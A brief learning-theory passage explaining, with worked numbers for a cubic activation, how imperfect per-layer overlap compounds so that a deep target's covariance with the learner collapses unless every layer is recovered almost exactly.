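A pure degree-3 activation scaled to variance 1 has $g(x)=x^3$. If the overlap is 0.9 in every layer, the covariance is 0.73 in a network with one hidden layer, but only 0.016 with three. Even if the overlap is 0.99, the three-layer covariance is 0.68. A deep target is therefore hard to predict until the learner has recovered every layer almost exactly.
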